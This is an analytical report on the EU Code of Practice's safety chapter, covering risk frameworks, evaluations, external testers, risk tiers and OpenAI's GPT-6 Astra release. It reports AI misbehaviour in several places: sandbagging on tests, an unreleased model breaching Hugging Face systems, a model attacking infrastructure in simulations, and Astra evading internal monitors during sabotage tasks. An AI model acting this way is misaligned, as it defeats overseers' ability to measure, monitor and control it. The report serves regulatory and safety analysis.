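In most rows, the Code fixes the subject a company must address and lets the company choose the content, provided it justifies its choice. The row on outside bodies is the least demanding, because a company that gives governments no say can just state that. The forecast is more demanding because a signatory must explain its assumptions and uncertainties, and the AI Office can later compare the estimate with what happened. Companies may base their estimates on joint forecasts with other providers, which could make the estimates more accurate but also make it easier for all the providers to make the same mistake.

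Much of the rest is easy to write. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, drafted a template Framework based mainly on the chapter. Its description of the process follows the chapter closely, and a company could adopt such passages almost unchanged. Frameworks will differ mainly in their tiers, trigger points and forecasts.

The deadlines for confirming the Framework and sending it to the AI Office prevent a company from writing its first rules after release. But a company that waits until both deadlines would leave the AI Office only about a week to read the Framework before the model goes on the market. Commitment 1 doesn't require the AI Office's approval, so the company needn't wait for a reply.

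The signatory must then follow the framework it has written. Measure 1.2 requires lighter tests at the trigger points, monitoring after release, and a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market. The lighter tests don't have to meet the chapter's standards for full evaluations, so a company can automate them and run them often.

Under Measure 1.3, every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the text changed. If xAI or Google DeepMind had revised a Framework under this rule, it would have had to give the AI Office the reasons that outsiders lacked in 2025, but Commitment 1 does not require companies to publish them. SB 53 is stronger on this point because it requires companies to publish their justification.

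Signatories must also assess the Framework at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market. They must do so sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think it no longer works or that they are not following it, for example after a serious incident or a near miss. In the assessment, they must consider whether the Framework suits their current models and those they expect over the following year. They must also list each time they departed from the Framework, explain why, and include a plan to prevent any further breaches they foresee.

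The Code requires each company to look for breaches of its own Framework, which goes beyond what most companies had promised. Of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied, seven scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic and G42 firmly committed to outside reviews of whether they followed their frameworks. But under Commitment 1 the company does the assessment itself. Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office access to the Framework and its updates but doesn't mention the assessment.

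Vague wording in its Framework helps a signatory less than it would help a company under SB 53, because the Code's other nine commitments apply whatever the Framework contains. Under Commitment 4, for instance, a signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the model's systemic risks acceptable. So its Framework couldn't allow it to release a model whose risks it considers unacceptable on the grounds that competitors are doing the same. But the company writes the criteria for "acceptable" and could loosen them.

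### How OpenAI and Anthropic say they comply

OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. It presents compliance largely as a continuation of the company's existing practices of testing models before release, publishing reports on them, and bringing in outside testers. OpenAI had described compliance the same way when it signed the Code a year earlier. The document lists policies and programmes but doesn't report whether OpenAI has found any breaches of its own Framework. OpenAI also asks for rules that remain flexible.

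OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 as both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its Framework under the Code. The document's definition of systemic risk includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, figures that resemble California's thresholds and have no equivalent in the AI Act. OpenAI's promise to publish a changelog within 30 days of a material update also matches California's deadline. But the document does cover requirements specific to the Code, such as a plan to remedy breaches.

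OpenAI's framework is least detailed on harmful manipulation, one of the four specified systemic risks. OpenAI describes three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and gives no tiers. It estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three. The company argues that monitoring after release deals with manipulation better than testing beforehand, which is plausible for covert influence campaigns. But Commitment 3 requires an estimate for every identified risk, and signatories must always identify manipulation.

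The summary is also vague about trigger points. OpenAI says it may run lighter tests "from time to time", for example when it releases an updated model. It gives no dates for when it expects a model to reach a higher tier. The full Framework may contain these details, since companies can leave sensitive information out of a public summary, but only the AI Office, which has an unredacted copy, can check.

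Anthropic praised the Code as an example of flexible safety standards when it announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign. In December 2025 the company described its Frontier Compliance Framework as covering cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. By July 2026 the description on its transparency page also included harmful manipulation. Anthropic doesn't explain the addition, but the Code's fixed list of risks is a likely reason, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out manipulation.

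Anthropic's voluntary policy now covers a narrower range of risks than its compliance framework, although both companies describe their voluntary policies as the place where they may go beyond the law. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its categories and no longer mentions cyber operations, which the old version had kept under assessment without making them a full category. The compliance framework still covers all of them. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the changes in the policy and suggest that Anthropic may think these risks are unlikely to lead to catastrophe.

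## Identifying the risks and testing the model

Once a company has a Framework, it has to apply it to each model. Under Commitment 2 it identifies the model's systemic risks, and under Commitment 3 it analyses each of them. The company only has to test for, estimate and reduce the risks it has identified, so the first step determines the scope of the rest.

### Two routes to a list of risks

Measure 2.1 provides two routes. The shorter one puts the four specified systemic risks on every signatory's list, whatever the model. Samwald and colleagues define them in Appendix 1.4:

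- CBRN risks come from a model that enables attacks or accidents, for example by making a weapon much easier to design or obtain.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

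The chapter sets a common baseline of risks that every company must consider, so a company can't leave out loss of control because its managers think it far-fetched. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, SaferAI founder Campos (2025) complains that companies had been "cherry picking" their risks, and calls the baseline one of the biggest changes in this part of the chapter.

The longer route is an open search, in which the company lists candidate risks under five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Appendix 1.1 gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", from major accidents and privacy to non-human welfare and the concentration of power. The company must also take into account incidents, what it knows about similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office or its Scientific Panel of independent experts.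 The AI Office can therefore get a new risk considered without amending the Code.

The company then checks each candidate against the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. Six other characteristics, such as speed and irreversibility, count towards a finding of systemic risk but aren't required. The appendix also lists 37 possible sources of risk, including the ability to evade human oversight, a tendency to hallucinate, and the number of people using the model.

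*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the two routes as a compromise between people who wanted to focus on extreme dangers and people equally concerned about matters such as fundamental rights. The compromise favours the first group, because the four compulsory risks mostly come from the field of AI safety and barely touch fundamental rights, except under manipulation. A company has to address a risk of large-scale discrimination only if its own search identifies it.

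### One risk, two defensible answers

Suppose a company's model runs a chatbot that millions of people use for companionship and advice, and doctors report that long conversations have deepened some users' depression or delusions. Public mental health is one of the examples in Appendix 1.1, so the company has to consider it.

The company could find that the risk isn't systemic. It might argue that chatbots built on much weaker models have had the same effect, so the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. Since a systemic risk must be specific to those capabilities, the inquiry would end there.

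A competitor with the same facts could reach the opposite conclusion. Its newer model retains more information about each user, is more persuasive and keeps people talking for longer, so the harm grows with the model's abilities. The harm can also spread at scale because the model has millions of users.

The competitor must now write scenarios for the risk, test for it, estimate its probability and severity, set criteria for accepting it, and normally bring in outside evaluators. The first company needn't do any of this, so it has a reason to prefer the narrow reading. However, under one of the Code's recitals, signatories should interpret Appendix 1 in good faith where it is in doubt, in light of how probable and severe the harm is, although the company makes that interpretation itself.

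Few people would see the first company's reasoning. Its Model Report must describe how it searched for risks of the five types and explain why it identified the systemic risks it did. The chapter doesn't expressly require the company to list the risks it rejected or give its reasons for rejecting them. The company must keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment, but the AI Office can see these only if it asks. The public gets at most a summary with high-level results.

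The chapter prescribes how providers search for risks but lets them choose which risks to identify, as long as they justify the choice. The regulator may never read that justification. Ofcom leaves less discretion, since even a "negligible" rating must be recorded, and the chapter has no equivalent of Ofcom's Register of Risks.

### From scenarios to estimates

Signatories develop scenarios for each identified risk, describing how it could turn into harm. Measure 2.2 lets signatories decide the number of scenarios and their level of detail, as long as both are "appropriate". Campos still regards the scenarios as a major step. He says that, apart from Meta, companies have almost never published the scenarios behind their danger thresholds, which makes the thresholds hard to criticise.

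Commitment 3 then sets out five kinds of analysis.

The company gathers relevant background information that isn't tied to the particular model. Measure 3.1 suggests methods such as literature reviews, incident databases, expert interviews and checks of the training data for signs of tampering. The company chooses the methods and decides how deep to go, so the measure sets only a loose aim.

**Evaluations** test what the model can do, what it tends to do and what effects it has. They must be at least state-of-the-art. Signatories can choose their methods, but all must include open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour that nobody predicted.

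In risk modelling, the company traces how the model could lead to harm. For a biological weapon, it might ask who would try to make one, which steps the model would make easier, and which obstacles would remain. The Code requires state-of-the-art methods for this but doesn't name any.

**Estimation.** The company must estimate the probability and severity of harm for every identified risk, but Measure 3.4 does not prescribe the form of the estimate, which can be purely qualitative. The measure's examples include the single word "moderate" and a matrix entry that combines an unlikely event with a high impact.

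Campos hopes for something more informative, such as a 1–10% chance that someone misuses a model to kill more than a thousand people. Under the measure, one company could write that and another could write "moderate", and the AI Office couldn't tell whether they meant the same thing. Describing risk in words is reasonable for loss of control, where there is no record of past disasters to calculate from, but harder to defend for cyber offence, where companies can use data about real attacks. Harmful manipulation is a separate problem. OpenAI's public framework gives no estimate for it, and the Commission made it a focus of the third meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*.

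After releasing a model, the company keeps gathering information that could show the risk is no longer acceptable. It must take into account 11 example methods, including rewards for people who report flaws and searches of public forums for signs of misuse. If it runs its own products on the model, it must also monitor the model in those products.

Measure 3.5 is much more exact about outside researchers. A signatory must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to any written reasoning those versions produce. It must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. It may not train its models on their tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not intentionally disrupting the service. It also can't delay publication of their findings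 by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. These rules are mostly fixed, although the signatory decides how many evaluators are adequate.

### What Appendix 3 requires of the tests

Appendix 3 sets the standards for evaluations in a full risk assessment. It mixes firm requirements with indications of what would usually satisfy them:

| Subject | Firm requirement | Indication only |
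|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality | Results are valid within the test, valid as a guide to the outside world, and reproducible | Large samples, repeated runs, peer review |
| Drawing out the model's abilities | At least match the likely misusers and the expected use of the model | Extra computing time, better tools, fine-tuning |
| Testing staff | Combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk | A PhD, a published test, or three years' relevant work |
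| Time | Enough to design, run and analyse the tests competently | At least 20 business days for most risks and methods |
| Outside evaluators | Required unless an exception applies | A public call open for 20 business days as a way to search |

The requirements in the middle column set aims. The glossary says that a test with internal validity is "as accurate as scientifically possible", but it sets no sample size or confidence level. Appendix 3 names no benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) or other specific test and sets no pass mark, so two signatories could satisfy it with entirely different tests.

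The most demanding requirement is on elicitation, the Code's term for drawing out a model's abilities. A model often looks weaker than it is because testers have prompted it badly or given it no tools. It may also underperform on purpose when it detects a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise both problems. If a company's scenario involves criminals retraining the model to stop refusing requests and then connecting it to hacking software, its testers must be able to do the same.

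This firm requirement has a weakness, because the minimum standard of elicitation depends on a scenario that the company writes. If the scenario involves only a lone amateur typing questions into a chatbot, testers need only match what that amateur could elicit. The AI Office has some means of catching this, because the Model Report must include the results of the risk modelling and explain how the testers elicited the model. The report must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, one of the few exact numbers in this part of the chapter.

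Companies have often given outside testers much less than 20 business days. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They argue that evaluators can usually find only obvious problems in that time, because they can't build their own tests or rerun the ones that fail. Longer testing periods can delay a release, and the company may change the model so much in the meantime that the released version differs from the one tested.

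The Code gives 20 days as an example of a period that is appropriate "for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods", so a company that allows only a week would have to explain why its case is unlike most others. Charnock and colleagues at one point describe the 20 days as a requirement, which is stronger than the Code's wording.

The Code is less clear about how much of the model evaluators should see. Appendix 3.4 requires "adequate" access, including access to the model's internal workings "as appropriate". Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can only question the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal data and the ability to retrain the model on chosen examples, and white-box access includes everything. The researchers match these levels to the three standards in the Code's definition of "appropriate": best practice,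 the state of the art, and more innovative methods. If they are right, black-box access alone would often be too little for a full assessment, because Measure 3.2 requires evaluations to be at least state-of-the-art. The Code doesn't state this explicitly, and the researchers think black-box access might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.

### Outside evaluators

Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must run their own tests and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model for each systemic risk. This goes beyond earlier practice. Google DeepMind, for instance, wrote in its framework that it "may" use external evaluators if it needed another signal, and Stelling and colleagues gave the company 10% on third-party replication of its evaluations.

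The outside testers must have expertise in the risk and experience of testing models, protect sensitive information, and agree to keep any commercial secrets they need access to. The company must give them adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their tests without their permission. The company still decides whether to release the model, and explains in its Model Report whether and how their input affected the decision.

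Under the Code, an evaluator counts as independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and is free to reach its own conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that evaluators need good relations with developers to gain access to future models, so they may soften their criticism even if nobody tells them to. The Code's definition doesn't clearly cover this pressure.

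The AI Office has begun to define who qualifies as an independent external evaluator. In July 2026 it showed experts from 19 organisations a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Office says its views may change. If it settles on a scoring system, companies will have much less freedom in choosing evaluators, although the text of the chapter will be the same. The Office has also scheduled a workshop for January 2027 on "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside a company with access like an employee's. The Commission's *Call for participants* leaves most of the details open, including how much these evaluators should see and what they could publish.

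A signatory may go without outside evaluators if it fails to find qualified ones despite an early search. The think tank interface, in its *Position Statement*, had recommended requiring a four-week search for an exemption. The Code mentions a four-week public call only as an example of how to search. A signatory that uses this exception must explain it in the Model Report and count the missing outside check as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

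*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that a shortage of evaluators may limit what companies can do. But 19 organisations have enough experience to advise the AI Office, so a large company would find it harder to argue that nobody was available. If evaluators decline because a company offers them three days and no internal access, the company has hardly met its duty to provide adequate time and access.

### The exception for similar models

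Outside evaluation is also unnecessary when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. Campos gives the example of a company that trains a large, a medium and a small model together. If the company shows that the largest is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it makes sense to spend most of the effort on the largest.

The company first needs a safe reference model. This can be a model that has passed the chapter's full risk assessment and whose Model Report the AI Office has. It can also be a model released before the Code was published in July 2025, which may never have had such an assessment. In both cases the company must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

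Say that model A is the reference, and the company wants to release model B without outside tests for cyber offence. It runs three lightweight benchmarks, each with a margin of error of one percentage point. The names and scores are invented:

| Benchmark | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Finding known software flaws | 62% | 61% |
| Writing code that exploits them | 48% | 50% |
| Attacking a small test network | 35% | 35% |

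Appendix 2.2 has three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different risk scenario for B. Assume that this is so.

Next, B's scores must all be lower than or equal to A's, within a negligible margin of error. B fails this condition on the second benchmark, where it scores two points higher. But the company may disregard "minor increases" in capability that cause no material increase in risk, and the appendix doesn't set a number of points that counts as minor. The company could argue that two points on a quick test give attackers nothing new. It must also leave a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement error. With a one-point error on each score, the true gap could be as large as four points, so the company would have to show that its argument also holds for a four-point gap.

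Finally, the models must have no known difference that could materially increase the risk. If B can work unattended for hours and A can't, the exception should not apply, even if their scores are identical.

If B passes, the company can skip outside evaluators for cyber offence, both before release and during monitoring. It still has to do its own analysis, although it needn't repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is still valid. A model counts as similarly safe for one risk at a time, so B may still need outside tests for CBRN. If B is similarly safe for every identified risk, the company also doesn't have to update its Model Report every six months.

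The gains from a series of such releases could add up. Once B has completed its own assessment, Appendix 2 doesn't expressly stop the company from using B as the reference for model C. After five releases that each gain two points, the latest model would be ten points ahead of A, and outsiders might not have tested any of the five for cyber offence before release. The company can't use the exception if it has reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially increased, so it would have to ignore a lot of evidence to let this happen. But it doesn't have to compare the latest model with A. If a reference model loses its safe status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

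The conditions for the exception are firm, but the provider decides whether an increase is minor. It must justify that decision in the Model Report, which the AI Office receives automatically.

### Should the Code name the tests?

The best reason for the Code to name specific tests is that the AI Office could then compare companies. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) finds that evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. If one company reports its score on a private virology quiz and another reports how much its model helped students in a laboratory, a regulator can't rank the two models. An earlier GovAI report, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, recommended that companies measure their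 safeguards against shared benchmarks.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, adds that companies decide what counts as a conclusive result and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose that these are choices. This is a little too strong for signatories, who must record key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request. But she is right that the choices matter. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, sorted 19 public benchmarks under the four specified risks and scored 18 models. The scores were 14 to 37 points lower when they used worst-case results instead of averages. So to make companies' results comparable, the Code would have to specify how to calculate the scores as well as which benchmarks to use.

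One argument against naming tests is that the best-known ones measure the wrong things. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model, checked against human judgements, to sort almost 195,000 questions from six popular benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the Code. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned reliability. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. But the six benchmarks were mostly general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and none specialised in dangerous abilities. The study shows that a regulator shouldn't pick from the most popular benchmarks, but there are others to pick from. A year later, Emmerson and colleagues had public benchmarks for all four risks, including loss of control.

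A bigger problem is how quickly benchmarks became saturated in 2025 and 2026, meaning that the best models scored too highly for the tests to tell them apart. On the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025 and its GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. Tests of dangerous abilities haven't lasted much longer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, although no model had beaten even its small, weakly defended network before April.

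ARC-AGI-2 went from almost untouched to almost solved in 18 months. Ofcom took 21 months to bring in its hash-matching measure for intimate images, so a test made compulsory through a similar process could be useless by the time it took effect, and companies could go on reporting meaningless passes. Naming a compulsory test would also give companies a reason to train for it, and Prandi and colleagues note that test questions already leak into training data. Scores near the maximum could also make the exception for similar models unreliable, because two models that both score 99% look equally safe even if one is far more dangerous. The requirement that the benchmarks be at least state-of-the-art should prevent this, if companies apply it strictly.

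These are good reasons to keep particular tests out of the Code, but they don't apply to a common format for reporting results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for chemical and biological benchmarks, covering what a test measures, how the company ran it and how the result affected its decisions. Such a format would still be useful after models had outgrown the tests. GovAI's October report also recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological tasks, and says that some of its recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

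The AI Office can also commission its own tests. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations, as part of a consortium led by the research group FAR.AI that covers all CBRN threats. The Office could run the same tests on every company's models, keep the questions secret and replace them when they become too easy, all without amending Appendix 3.

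## Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

Under Commitment 4, a company compares its test results and its estimate of each risk with the criteria in its Framework to decide whether the risks are acceptable.

### Setting the tiers

Measure 4.1 normally requires the company to define risk tiers for each systemic risk it has identified. The tiers must be measurable, be based on what the model can do and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. They may also take into account the model's tendencies, risk estimates or other suitable metrics.

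If tiers don't suit a particular risk, the company may use other criteria, except for the four specified systemic risks. A company worried about its chatbot's effect on public mental health could therefore do without capability tiers, but it would still need them for cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

This makes the lack of tiers for harmful manipulation in OpenAI's public framework more serious, because monitoring after release can't replace tiers for a specified risk. Unless the unredacted Framework contains tiers for manipulation, OpenAI is not following the measure, which the AI Office can check by reading it.

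Measurability is harder to check. OpenAI's top cyber tier includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The wording doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how much protection makes one "hardened". OpenAI says it uses a "holistic judgment" of the evidence, including tests and expert opinion, to decide whether a model has reached a tier. That is sensible while the tests are imperfect, but two competent teams could apply the same definition to the same results and disagree.

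The company must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify why this method ensures that it is. A company can release a model even in its highest tier if it concludes that its safeguards are good enough.

Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the Code's drafts, reads the tiers more strictly in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He says companies will have to decide in advance which levels of capability would be unacceptable, instead of using their discretion around the time of release. That goes further than the text, which requires a company to describe in advance, at a high level, which safeguards each tier calls for, but lets it judge whether they work once it has built them.

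Measure 4.1 also requires a decision on the overall systemic risk, because several tolerable risks can add up to an intolerable one. Suppose a company estimates a 1% chance per year of catastrophe from each of the four specified risks, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. The company might accept 1% but not 3.9%. But if it has described all four risks only as "moderate", which Measure 3.4 allows, it can't do this calculation, and the chapter doesn't prescribe another way to combine them.

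### The safety margin

The company must leave a safety margin when it applies its criteria. The margin must allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, testers having failed to draw out its full abilities, and people getting round the safeguards. The company should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been.

For example, suppose a company's second cyber tier starts at a 50% success rate on a set of hacking tasks, and its new model scores 42%. Outside testers scored five points higher with the company's previous model than its own staff did, and the company expects better tools to add six points in the months after release. With both allowances the score is 53%, so the company should treat the model as having reached the tier. A competitor with the same results might expect only two points from better tools, which would put its score at 49% and let it keep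 the lighter safeguards.

Both companies have allowed for later improvements and weak testing, and their reasoning differs only in a forecast that nobody can yet check. Measure 4.1 requires a margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk" but gives no minimum size. Each company therefore chooses and justifies its own margin, and must give the details in its Model Report.

OpenAI describes one kind of margin in its public framework. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. This has a downside for the company when a model turns out to be less capable than it feared.

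### When the risk is too high

Measure 4.2 is much firmer. A signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or if it can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, it must make them acceptable before proceeding. It must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then identify, analyse and judge the risks again.

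The measure sets no limit on the number of rounds, so a company can keep adding safeguards until it is satisfied.

Because the rule covers development as well as release, a company may have to stop training a model it plans to sell. But Papadatos says the AI Act regulates only models placed on the EU market, which leaves out models a company uses solely for its own research. He calls this a crucial gap for loss of control. An event in the summer of 2026 supports his concern, when an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). If Papadatos is right about the Act's scope, Measure 4.2 wouldn't apply to such a model unless OpenAI put it on the EU market.

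### A decision without a number

Neither the AI Act nor the chapter states how likely a disaster may be before a company must hold its model back. One company could tolerate a one-in-a-hundred chance of a mass-casualty attack and another only one in a million, and both could meet the rules on the form of their risk tiers. The AI Office would then accept or reject each limit based on the company's justification for it.

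In aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the limit, though manufacturers can argue about whether their designs meet it. Papadatos cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit of fewer than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in OpenAI's framework define how severe an event must be to count, but they don't set an acceptable probability for such an event.

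To add a limit like the aviation one to Commitment 4, the AI Office would first have to require numerical estimates, because nobody can tell whether an estimate of "moderate" is above or below one in a million. For some risks, numerical estimates would be little better than guesses.

### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

The release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how a company makes this decision under pressure. OpenAI's voluntary safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, has two main danger levels. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. When OpenAI published this version in April 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet worked out how to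 respond to Critical capabilities.

OpenAI needed one 16 months later. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, it said it could no longer rule out that Astra, then in development, was Critical for cyber offence. It paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet new security controls. On 18 August it said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

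On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying computer. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

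OpenAI released the model two days later. It had concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and it gave several reasons:

- Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests that used tricks to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
- In simulations based on the Hugging Face breach, Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off. Astra never did.
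- Only a small group of testers would at first have access to the most advanced cyber abilities.
- Automated monitors would check the model's reasoning and actions, and stop activity that looked unauthorised.

OpenAI's response was close to what Measure 4.2 requires. It acted when it could foresee a problem, restricted the model, strengthened the safeguards and then reassessed. It also delayed parts of the development and release of a valuable product because of a threshold it had written itself, which counts against the view that companies ignore their own limits.

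But outsiders can't tell what standard the safeguards had to meet. At a refusal rate of 91.5%, the model still failed to refuse about one in twelve test requests, although OpenAI has other layers of protection behind it. The company's public framework sets no minimum rate, so OpenAI could have described a result of 85% in the same words.

The monitoring raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol does, and can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage tasks. OpenAI also says that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. A safety margin under Measure 4.1 must allow for such monitoring failures. The Model Report must describe OpenAI's margin, so the AI Office should be able to see how large it was, but the public documents give no figure.

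### What comes after the top tier

Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results are therefore better evidence of what the models can do than of what a criminal could do with the public version. A model's abilities matter most in deciding which tier it has reached.

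OpenAI's published frameworks have no tier above Critical. Tier 3, the highest cyber tier in the framework it wrote for the Code in May 2026, has almost the same definition as Critical. OpenAI may have added a higher tier to its unredacted Framework, and it could add one in its rewrite of the Preparedness Framework.

If it hasn't, its cyber tiers no longer meet Measure 4.1, because GPT-6 Astra has reached all of them. OpenAI can't switch to another kind of criterion, since cyber offence is a specified risk. It would need a fourth tier, and should have had one before judging Astra's risks acceptable for release. It would also have to describe the safeguards that tier requires and estimate when one of its models will reach it.

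That tier is hard to define. OpenAI could require a model to meet both conditions for Critical instead of either one, but Astra may already meet both. Its attack on the browser is evidence for the first condition, and the UK network tests are evidence for the second. OpenAI also can't use the UK network as the threshold for the new tier, because both models have already beaten it.

Other tests still leave some room to measure improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for Sol, but solved none in the "Elite" category. OpenAI could define a tier partly by success on challenges like the "Elite" ones, after checking that GPT-6.2 Astra can't solve them either.

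The chapter doesn't specify how far beyond a model's current abilities the next tier should be. If OpenAI set it just above Astra's abilities, its next model might reach it within months, and the company would have to write another. If it chose a remote tier, such as the ability to shut down a whole country's power grid unaided, the tier would remain unreached but have little effect on decisions for years. Measure 4.1 requires "appropriate" tiers and a justification, so the AI Office could challenge a tier that was obviously too remote.

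OpenAI would also have to decide what a fourth tier requires. It has just strengthened its safeguards for the third tier, and a fourth tier with the same safeguards would add nothing. OpenAI would have to name protections it doesn't yet use or state that it would not release a model that reached the fourth tier.

### Who should set the limit

The case against letting companies set their own limits is that they have a large financial interest in the answer, while other people bear much of the risk. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, led the tests, built the safeguards and decided that they were sufficient. It released Astra less than four weeks after its first warning about the model, and during that time it was rewriting the policy it was applying. Outside evaluators can check a company's claims about what a model can do, but under Commitment 4 the company decides whether the danger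 is acceptable. The AI Office may reject the company's justification, but the company doesn't need the Office's approval to release the model.

The company must follow a set procedure and explain its decision, but it still judges for itself whether a risk is acceptable, which is the most important question in the chapter. How much risk the public should bear is also a political question, and expertise in building models doesn't qualify a company to answer it.

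Papadatos accepts that thresholds set by regulators would be more consistent, but replies that they are hard to define for every risk because AI risk management is so young. Aviation regulators have long records of flights and accidents, whereas nobody has a comparable record for loss of control over AI. Any figure would therefore be largely arbitrary, and a company could meet it by adjusting the assumptions behind its estimate. An overly generous limit might also do harm, because companies could treat every risk below it as officially approved.

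The reply is convincing on numerical limits for loss of control but weaker on common tiers, which don't depend on knowing the probability of a disaster. Ofcom doesn't set an acceptable amount of illegal content either, but it publishes tables that help services decide what counts as high risk, and its codes set out what a high-risk service should do. The Code leaves companies to decide both what counts as high risk and what to do about it.

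For some risks, the companies' definitions are already similar. OpenAI's second CBRN tier covers models that give meaningful help to people with basic technical training who want to create known biological or chemical threats. The trigger for Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards was much the same. A regulator could combine these into one definition without adding much. A common definition for loss of control would be premature, since OpenAI describes most of its tiers for that risk as "exploratory".

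Common tiers would need frequent revision. OpenAI's models reached the top cyber tier 16 months after the company published it in the 2025 framework. The AI Office might be able to update common tiers faster by issuing guidance on which tiers count as "appropriate" for cyber offence and CBRN, because signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with its guidance. Companies would still apply the tiers to their own models, but would no longer each set their own danger levels.

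## Choosing safeguards and securing the model

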